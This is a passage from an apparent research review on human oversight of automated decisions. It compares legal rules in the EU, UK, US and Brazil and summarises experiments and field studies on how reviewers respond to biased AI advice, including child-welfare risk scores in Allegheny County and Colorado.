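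The directive also requires platforms to consult workers' representatives about introducing automated systems or substantially changing how they use them, and to involve them in evaluating the systems' effects at least every two years. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country pays for an expert to help the representatives, provided that the cost is proportionate. Consultation does not give the representatives a veto, and it is easier to organise for workers, who may already have a union, than for benefit claimants or people seeking loans, who seldom have an elected representative.

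### The British rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed the part on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. The old article banned solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new articles generally permit them with safeguards, but still ban those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, unless an exception applies. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

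Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The article does not define "meaningful", though organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. A future government could use this power to require that reviewers have enough time and information, or to allow a brief glance at a screen to count.

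The same section sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions are not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a person to accept, reject or influence them. A process would seem to meet this standard even if the officer never uses that opportunity. Police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement.

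Human involvement and human intervention are separate ideas in these rules. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explains in *What are the ADM safeguards?* that involvement happens while an organisation is making a decision and helps determine whether the rules apply. Intervention is a review after a solely automated decision, and the reviewer must be able to change the result. People therefore have a right to human intervention only when no human was meaningfully involved in the original decision.

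In DWP's advances system, a claimant whom a caseworker refuses has no rights under Article 22C if the caseworker's involvement was meaningful, and must rely on the benefit system's own procedures. Oddly, on a literal reading, a claimant whom the system pays without any human check has the right to contest the decision, because the definition of a significant decision is not limited to harmful ones.

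The distinction also gives organisations a reason to describe their AI as support for human decisions. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, an ICO report on recruitment found that many employers described their tools this way, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved and the tools were in practice making the decisions. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, for consultation in March 2026. The final version was still forthcoming in mid-November, according to the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026).

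### When AI advises and an official signs

Even with clear guidance, the safeguards would not cover a decision in which an official is meaningfully involved but relies heavily on AI. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, proposes filling this gap with an older rule of public law. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, judges held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A minister had ordered a council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools. The minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, but had not found out whether it could manage without them.

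Samiul Huq argues that, when AI materially influences a decision, those steps should include checking both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much an authority must check would depend on the power it is using and how heavily it relies on the AI. This would bring some of Green's demand for evidence into law without new legislation.

Courts largely let the authority decide how far to inquire, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Samiul Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because an authority that depends on a system cannot make a rational decision without information about the system's reliability.

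That reply is convincing for an office that buys a scoring tool and never tests it. It is less convincing when an authority has measured a disparity and keeps using the tool, as DWP did after finding that its model was less often correct when it referred older claimants. A court that asked only whether the department had informed itself might find that it had. Claimants would probably need equality law to challenge the disparity itself. The *Tameside* duty also binds only public authorities, not private employers or lenders, and people can hardly invoke it if they don't know that an official used AI.

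Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has proposed broader changes. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee took evidence about AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause and profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people. It also wants stronger data protection rules, and its summary in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention.

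The committee's transparency proposal would help people use the *Tameside* duty. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that organisations would have to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people and what they use it for. The committee also recommends prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and public consultation on which uses to ban. Consulting the public about banned uses is different from consulting claimants about a particular benefits model. The recommendations have no legal force. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

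### American federal agencies

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memos from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees them. Its March 2024 memo, M-24-10, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. M-25-21, which replaced it in April 2025, uses the single term "high-impact" for such AI and gave agencies a year to comply. Both memos focus on AI whose output is a principal basis for a significant decision. Under the 2025 memo, a system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules just by having someone sign off, as it might avoid the British safeguards.

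The two memos differ more on consultation. For AI that affected rights, the 2024 memo required agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, and to use their feedback in decisions about the system. If the feedback led an agency to conclude that the AI would do more harm than good, the agency was not supposed to use it. The 2025 memo replaced this with consultation of end users and the public, where appropriate. The end users of a benefits tool may be the caseworkers who operate it, so an agency could consult its own staff and invite general comments without trying to reach the claimants most likely to suffer from the tool's errors.

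The 2025 memo kept most of the earlier duties on human review. Agencies must still train the people who operate high-impact AI, provide suitable human oversight, and offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memo dropped the option, where practicable, to choose a human alternative to an AI-assisted decision. It also dropped the explicit requirements to assess effects on equity and reduce algorithmic discrimination, although impact assessments must still consider civil rights.

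Both versions let senior officials waive the minimum practices. The memos give individuals no rights enforceable in court, and they do not bind state governments, which administer much of the American welfare system, including Medicaid and food assistance.

### Review without a human in Brazil

Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 General Data Protection Law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including decisions about credit and employment profiles, but it does not require a human reviewer. The original text required one, but the government removed the requirement before the law took effect. When Congress tried to restore it in 2019, the president vetoed the change, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. A company can therefore answer a request by running a second automated check.

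This avoids having to find enough reviewers, but a second check that uses the same data may repeat the first one's mistake. Article 20 also contains a safeguard for groups. People can ask for the criteria behind a decision, and if the company refuses, citing commercial secrecy, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. A good audit could expose a disparity that no single file would show, and it would need far fewer people than reviewing every decision. But the authority may choose not to audit, and Article 20 does not require anyone to consult affected people.

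| Law or policy | Decisions or systems covered | Duty of human review | Duty to consult affected people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 22 and 35 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, including scores on which others draw strongly | On request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Seek their views for an impact assessment, where appropriate |
| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 27 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Competent, trained people with authority and support oversee the system, but usually need not approve each decision | None; the preamble suggests it |
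| Platform Work Directive | Automated systems that manage platform workers | A person takes any decision to restrict, suspend or end an account | Consult workers' representatives and involve them in evaluations at least every two years |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D and 35 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | On request, after the decision | Seek their views for an impact assessment, where appropriate |
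| US memo of 2024 (replaced) | Federal AI that affects rights or safety | Oversight of significant decisions; for AI affecting rights, human consideration on appeal, where practicable | For AI affecting rights, consult affected communities, including underserved ones |
| US memo of 2025 | High-impact federal AI | Suitable oversight, with timely human review on appeal, where appropriate | Consult end users and the public, where appropriate |
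| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | Solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests | Review on request, but the reviewer need not be human | None |

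## Controlled experiments on reviewers and biased recommendations

EU law will require many organisations to appoint reviewers, but not to measure how those reviewers affect disparities. Researchers can measure this effect in an experiment by giving some people advice from a biased AI system and others fair advice or none. If they assign people at random, the groups are otherwise alike, so any consistent difference in their decisions comes from the advice.

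### Early experiments with risk scores

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that estimates the risk that the person will miss a hearing or be arrested again. To study how such scores affect people's judgement, Green and Chen (2019) trained a model on the records of 47,141 released defendants in *Disparate Interactions*. The model used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race. They then recruited 554 members of the public on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant read 25 profiles, which included race, and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10%. A randomly chosen group also saw the model's score. All participants could earn a bonus for accuracy.

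Green and Chen measured the score's influence as (*t* − *c*)/(*r* − *c*), where *t* is the average estimate of people who saw the score, *c* is the average estimate of people who did not, and *r* is the score. If people estimate a defendant's risk at 40% on average without the score and 50% with it, and the score is 60%, its influence is 0.5.

The score's upward effect on participants' risk estimates was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to override the score with a higher risk estimate when the defendant was Black. Both figures are relative differences. Although the model did not use race, Black defendants were disadvantaged both when participants followed the score and when they overrode it.

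Participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score did alone. More confident participants tended to do worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy. However, the median participant finished the tutorial, the surveys and all 25 predictions in 12 minutes, less than half a minute per defendant. A judge hears from lawyers and has to defend the decision, so Green and Chen call for similar research on judges before courts rely on these findings or on the scores.

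Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on public-sector decisions. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than they followed the same advice from a human expert, so the experiments gave no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, a pattern called selective adherence, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. In the third, 1,345 civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made officials more alert to bias. If so, their alertness may fade as the scandal becomes less recent. Officials may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

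### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The HR professionals chose whom to hire and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

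The applicants were 528 real people. In one task, a proxy for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In another, a proxy for creditworthiness, they received a loan of 100 points (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 points, and decided how much to return. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted which applicants would be in the top 30%. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

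The researchers first tried standard software for reducing bias, but the results were unsatisfactory when they protected both characteristics at once. Leaving the characteristics out lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85%, although both figures may be too high because the researchers set aside no data for testing. Other variables could also still act as proxies for the omitted characteristics. Income had high importance in the fair lending model but moderate importance in the generic one, so if men in the sample earned more, income could have brought back some of the effect of gender.

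The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair AI and 477 to receive advice from a generic AI. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those with an AI saw its grade for each of an applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic AI that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants performed.

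Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. The regression results in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), imply that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. German professionals picked an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals picked Italians and Germans about equally often.

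The generic AI favoured men and Germans, and it shifted the professionals' decisions towards both. It made them less likely to choose Italians, and the change was largest among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. The fair AI removed the preference for women, but German professionals who used it still favoured Germans.

Both publications report that the generic AI shifted choices towards men, but they differ on whether women as a whole ended up worse off than men. According to the 2024 paper, the AI turned a preference for women into discrimination against them. According to the results chapter of the 2025 report, it reduced the preference for women overall and reversed it among male professionals.

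These shifts occurred even though the professionals mostly ignored the advice. When the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two steps, the professionals chose the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Ignoring the advice cost them money. Lenders with the generic AI got back about 110 points on average, but would have got back 120 by following it every time. With or without AI, the professionals earned about as much as they would have by picking applicants at random.

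The warning also had little effect on people's opinions of the AI they used. Professionals who used the generic AI rated it as fair as others rated the fair AI. How much they said they had relied on the AI did not predict how often they followed it. An organisation would therefore learn little from an audit that asks reviewers whether they think critically about AI advice.

The experiment gives mixed evidence on selective adherence. According to the paper, people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. But professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred men, for instance, acted on that preference about as much with either AI as without one. This null result is useful because some researchers had feared that even a fair AI would help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely.

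Afterwards the researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment. The interviewees distinguished between their own biases, their organisation's and society's. They saw their job as representing their employer. They put the company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. Thirteen volunteers cannot represent two professions in two countries, but their answers suggest why telling people that a system discriminates may not be enough. In the experiment, the discriminatory AI was also more profitable to follow. A reviewer who puts the employer first has little reason to resist such a system unless the employer makes fairness part of the job.

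### Résumés and racial bias

People followed a biased AI much more closely in an American experiment. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked members of the public to screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status (such as construction manager) and half low-status (such as housekeeper). The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 rounds of screening.

In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, as indicated by their names and membership of student and cultural groups. All were men, and earlier raters had judged these four to be about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded rounds in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants had to choose both candidates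 from one group and one from the other.

The first round had no AI advice. In later rounds, the advice was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the average preferences of three real language models. Under severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The researchers did not reveal the bias, and told participants only that the study concerned efficiency and whether people and AI agreed.

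The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates, and how often participants chose both of them.

| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
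| Moderately favours other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the advice was biased, their choices moved towards whichever group it favoured. Most of these shifts were statistically significant, though a few under moderate bias were not.

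The 90% figure is the share of rounds in which participants chose both white candidates, and it can be converted into selection rates for each group. For high-status jobs, participants without AI selected about 75% of qualified candidates from each group. When the AI was severely biased towards white candidates, participants selected 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others, a gap of 40 percentage points. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.58, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Even the moderate bias, which imitates real models, produced rates of 87.5% and 62.5%, a ratio of 0.71.

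The results show how easily people can adopt an AI's biased recommendations, but not that they would choose a worse candidate because of them. The four résumés were nearly equal in quality and the participants had little time, so the AI's advice was one of the few things that distinguished the candidates. Someone with no reason to suspect bias could reasonably use that advice to break a tie. Employers also face such ties when many applicants meet the requirements, and consistently breaking them in one group's favour would create a large disparity.

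Participants' experience of hiring, familiarity with AI and beliefs about race did not predict how they responded to the advice. Their opinion of the advice did matter, but considering it unimportant did not reliably stop it from influencing them. When the AI severely favoured white candidates for high-status jobs and other candidates for low-status ones, participants who called its advice unimportant changed their choices by only 4 percentage points on average. When it severely favoured the opposite groups, their choices changed by 49 points. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise a familiar stereotype more easily than an unfamiliar bias. Alternatively, some participants may have noticed the AI favouring groups that employers often reject and been content to go along with it.

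### Compared with letting the AI decide

Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, which draws on the résumé experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately detect and correct an AI's bias. Such a rule may still be better than nothing, and Wilson and colleagues' data allow a comparison with having no reviewer. Under severe bias, participants departed from the AI in roughly 10% to 15% of rounds. For high-status jobs with an AI that favoured white candidates, accepting all its advice would have produced a 50-point gap in selection rates, and participants narrowed this to 40 points. Under moderate bias, which is the kind that real models show, participants made no significant difference.

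The JRC compared AI-assisted professionals with unaided ones, but not with an AI deciding alone. Its generic models gave gender high importance, so on their own they would probably have favoured men far more consistently than the professionals did. Human review may therefore have left a considerably smaller gender gap than full automation would have. But any such narrowing came from the professionals disregarding most advice, from the fair AI as well as the discriminatory one. Random selection would have picked applicants about as well and left no gap between the groups.

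Nobody has shown why people followed the AI so much more closely in one experiment than in the other. Wilson and colleagues' participants were members of the public, had a strict time limit and did not know about the bias. The JRC's participants were professionals, knew what their AI took into account and had already stated their own preferences. An experiment would have to change these conditions one at a time to find out which mattered.

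Participants in these experiments could not look for facts outside the file, and the JRC deliberately gave its models only information that the professionals could also see. The experiments therefore tested reviewers under the conditions where Green's objections to human oversight are strongest.

In other ways, the experiments may make reviewers look better than they would at work. Someone who judges 12 pairs of applicants, or four sets of résumés, does not get as tired as a caseworker who handles hundreds of files a week. No manager pressed participants to agree with the system. The stakes were also low, since a decision in the JRC experiment was worth only a few euros to anyone and the jobs in the American experiment were imaginary. Participants received no long-term training and could not learn from the results of their decisions, and rejected applicants could not appeal. Random assignment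 gives good evidence that biased advice changes decisions, but the effect could be larger or smaller in a working office. The participants were in Germany, Italy and the United States, so the experiments provide little evidence about clinics or welfare offices with hardly any trained staff.

### Why following and ignoring advice can both discriminate

Reviewers pass on an AI's biases when they rely on it too much and bring back their own when they rely on it too little. In the JRC experiment, Italian professionals took on the generic AI's bias against Italians, while German professionals kept their own biases even with the fair AI.

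Reviewers can introduce a disparity even when they override an AI equally often for each group. Suppose an AI approves 60 of 100 equally deserving applicants in each of two groups, and reviewers override it in 20 cases per group. In group A, they approve 15 applicants whom the AI refused and refuse 5 whom it approved. In group B, they approve 5 whom it refused and refuse 15 whom it approved. Group A ends up with 70 approvals and group B with 50, a gap of 20 percentage points. An organisation would need to record the direction of each override as well as the number to detect this.

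The right amount of reliance also depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models this relationship and finds that people do better by accepting more advice when the AI is much more accurate than they are and rejecting more when it is less accurate. If an AI is more accurate than its reviewers for one group and less accurate for another, a reviewer who trusts its advice equally for both would trust it too little for the first group and too much for the second.

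*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The researchers credit training in decision-making and AI, but people who enter a military academy differ from the public in other ways and were not randomly assigned there. The study also found that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that the two may need different remedies. A course that makes reviewers more sceptical could therefore reduce automation bias but worsen algorithm aversion.

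### Remedies

One possible remedy is to have reviewers form a view before they see the AI's recommendation. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of consumer reviews swayed people most when the summaries came first and were negative. The summaries had much less effect on people who had already read other customers' reviews. A benefits office could apply this by making caseworkers read the file and record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. But choosing a product is very different from judging a person, and the experiment did not measure discrimination.

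Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice would narrow a disparity only if their first impressions were fairer than that advice. It might have helped Wilson and colleagues' participants, who treated racial groups alike when they had no advice. It would have helped the JRC's German professionals less, since they favoured Germans from the start. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, even found that results for women and men were fairest when recruiters looked at the AI's suggested candidates first and then searched for more themselves.

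Another approach keeps the two judgements separate throughout. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The study found that this procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it did not test the effect on disparities.

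The procedure can narrow the gap between groups when reviewers are fair. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects 10% of eligible applicants in group A and 20% in group B, each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% in both groups, and all their errors are independent. The procedure then wrongly rejects 2.8% of group A and 4.6% of group B, so the gap falls from the AI's 10 percentage points to 1.8. If reviewers instead wrongly reject 30% of group B, the procedure wrongly rejects 17.4% of that group and the gap grows to 14.6 points. In practice, errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because applicants with little information on file are harder for both people and models to judge. The procedure also needs a reviewer for every case and, in the first example, a second reviewer for 18% of eligible applicants in group A and 26% in group B, which an understaffed office may not be able to provide.

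Wilson and colleagues tested a cheaper measure by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening résumés and others take it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took it first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job, but none of the direct comparisons between pairs of conditions was statistically significant. The significant result was that the test changed how choices varied with a job's status. The paper reports no comparable evidence that it reduced the influence of biased advice. Even if the effect is real, the test may have reduced people's own stereotyping without making them better at checking an AI.

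Evidence on warning people about a system's bias is also mixed. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which 260 people chose between German and Turkish job candidates and relied less on the AI when they noticed that it was biased. In the JRC experiment, professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one, even though they knew that the generic AI used gender and nationality. The two results are compatible if noticing a bias oneself has more effect than reading about it in the instructions. People who notice bias may also be more sceptical to begin with.

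EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends measures that go beyond the individual reviewer: clear guidelines on when to override the AI, continuous monitoring of the combined human-AI decisions, and data for reviewers on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals respond to what the interviewees said they lacked, but the JRC did not test them. A trial could randomly assign some reviewers to receive monthly figures on how they had treated each group, then compare their later decisions with those of colleagues who received none.

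## Field studies of staff who can override a tool

Some of the best evidence on how staff use risk scores at work comes from child protection in the United States. When someone calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, the agency has to decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator. A missed case can leave a child in danger, while a needless investigation can be traumatic for a family. A disparity can therefore harm a group through too many investigations or too few.

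### How Allegheny County scores a hotline call

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model for these decisions since August 2016. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, from the county's Department of Human Services, describes the model as a support for call workers, who combine its score with their own judgement. Before August 2016, staff closed 27% of the highest-risk cases without an investigation and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older page from the department.

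The first version combined two models trained on the county's records from 2010 to 2014. One estimated how likely the authorities were to remove a child from home, and the other how likely someone was to report the child again. Both used records of earlier child protection cases, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The software turned each probability into a score from 1 to 20, each covering a twentieth of cases. The worker saw the highest score from either model for any child in the report. If two children had removal scores of 9 and 12 and re-report scores of 15 and 17, the worker saw 17. The screen showed a red, yellow and green thermometer, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). If any child's removal score reached 18, the case also carried a "mandatory screen-in" label, but a worker could still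 close it with a supervisor's approval.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services introduced a second version of the tool in December 2018. The department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions predict only removal because a high re-report score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The department's page still described the tool as in use at the end of October 2026. The studies of workers' overrides below cover the first version.

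### When the displayed scores were wrong

A software fault in the tool's first version made some database queries wrongly return zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault to test whether workers noticed. They recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those in which the law or an open investigation gave workers no choice.

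Workers did pay attention to the tool. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but they chose different ones. Of the cases whose recalculated scores met the threshold for the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards.

However, they did not follow it blindly. They investigated 66% of the cases that displayed the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that displayed it in error. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators' findings supported these choices, as investigators opened a case for more than half of the children they looked into whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

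This is good evidence against pure automation bias, but it doesn't show that review removes a tool's errors. Workers still investigated more than half of the cases with a mistaken label, and nobody knows how many of those they would have investigated without the label. The study also counts a score as wrong when it differs from what the model should have produced. Workers who spot that kind of fault may not spot a bias in the model itself.

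Unlike many reviewers, the workers could look up the records that the software had misread and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced call workers kept closer to the score than colleagues who had done the job without it. It found no evidence that the link between experience and decisions differed by the child's race. Child welfare offices have high staff turnover, so they may become less able to spot bad scores as experienced workers leave.

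### What the tool would have done alone

In a larger analysis of the same county, published in 2022, Cheng and colleagues measured how far workers narrowed the racial gap that the tool would have produced by itself. County employees then told them that the data contained errors and that the county used a different file. The team reran everything in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of child records fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main finding barely changed. In the original data, the gap between Black and white children was 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 for workers with the tool. In the corrected data, the gaps were 17.9 and 7.1 points.

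The table gives the corrected shares of children investigated, with the ratios calculated from them.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points | 1.18 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points | 1.36 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points | 1.16 |

The county never let the tool decide alone, so the middle row assumes that the county would have investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. Those children make up 58% of the total, a larger share than workers investigated. Investigating more children can by itself widen a gap measured in percentage points. But the ratio is also clearly higher for the tool alone, so the larger number of investigations does not explain the whole difference.

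With the tool, the workers ended up with almost the same gap as before it arrived (first row). They prevented the tool from making the disparity much worse, but this comparison gives little sign that workers with the tool did better than workers alone. Stapleton and colleagues did not stress the before-and-after figures, because other things may have changed in the meantime.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) tried to isolate the tool's effect by comparing how decisions about Black and white children changed when the county introduced it. They found that the tool reduced the gaps in investigations and in how often investigated children were taken from home. Two of the three helped design the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their result is compatible with Stapleton and colleagues' because the two studies make different comparisons. A tool used alone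 can make more skewed decisions than the workers and still help them make less skewed ones.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, tested that possibility directly in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigate about 30% of them. The county's tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home, here within two years. It relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use race or the new allegation. Risk is not proportional to the score, since a score of 15 means a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 means 48%.

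Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households with a total of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams could see the score for only one group, and households that were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records. Their index combines six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046). Admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child, but this result is not quite significant at that level (p = 0.068). They had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. Most other methods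 they tried gave similar results, though a simple count of visits was less conclusive.

The evidence on disparities is weaker. In the group without scores, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children had more harmful hospital visits than other children. Access to the score appeared to cut these gaps by 50% to 80%, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant combined result, but the researchers withdrew it after finding an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

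Among children with below-average scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other children. Teams with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23 children, so a larger trial could find a very different gap. The trial was also too small to rule out that some Black children came to harm because teams no longer investigated them.

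Teams with the score seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate later had fewer hospital visits related to harm than the children teams without the score decided not to investigate, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

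The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With the score available, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's long history, so the team could focus on what had changed. Nearly all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Word counts are crude evidence, though, because a team might write "prior" more often just to explain a high score.

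Transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, another Colorado county, also suggest that workers rarely do what a score implies (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*). Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range and noticed very high or low ones. Those who disagreed with a score were unlikely to change their decision, and said that the tool put too much weight on history and lacked context. Caseworkers did not object in principle to using such a tool. Eiermann and colleagues conclude that the effects of these scores may be modest, which is a reason to be cautious about the larger estimates from the trial.

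### Correcting the tool and correcting the staff

Staff appear to have corrected the tool in Allegheny County, while using a tool appears to have corrected staff decisions in the Colorado trial. Much of this contrast arises because Stapleton and colleagues compare workers who have a tool with the tool alone, while Grimon and Mills mainly compare such workers with workers who have no tool.

Grimon and Mills also simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have led to considerably more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the teams carried out, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. In this county, the score seems to have curbed the staff's excessive readiness to investigate Black families, while the staff's discretion seems to have prevented the extra investigations of Hispanic and low-income children that would have resulted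 from following the score alone.

I suspect this worked because the tool and the team had different information. The tool summarised years of records, while the team had heard the new allegation. The county kept the tool's data narrow, partly to remind workers that their own diligence mattered. The professionals in the JRC experiment, by contrast, had no such new information to add.

Discussion among staff may also have helped. Banks's theory of oversight predicts that reviewers who confer with colleagues will catch more mistakes, and on some measures the Colorado tool reduced disparities more when larger teams used it. But nobody assigned team sizes at random, and no workers in the trial decided alone. Team discussion also takes staff time that many agencies don't have. The software cost less, at about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year afterwards.

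The racial makeup of the two counties' samples also differed greatly. Almost half of the children in the corrected Allegheny data were Black, compared with under 4% in the Colorado trial. A habit of over-investigating a small minority may be easier to correct than a disparity that affects half of an agency's cases.

### Recruiters in Denmark

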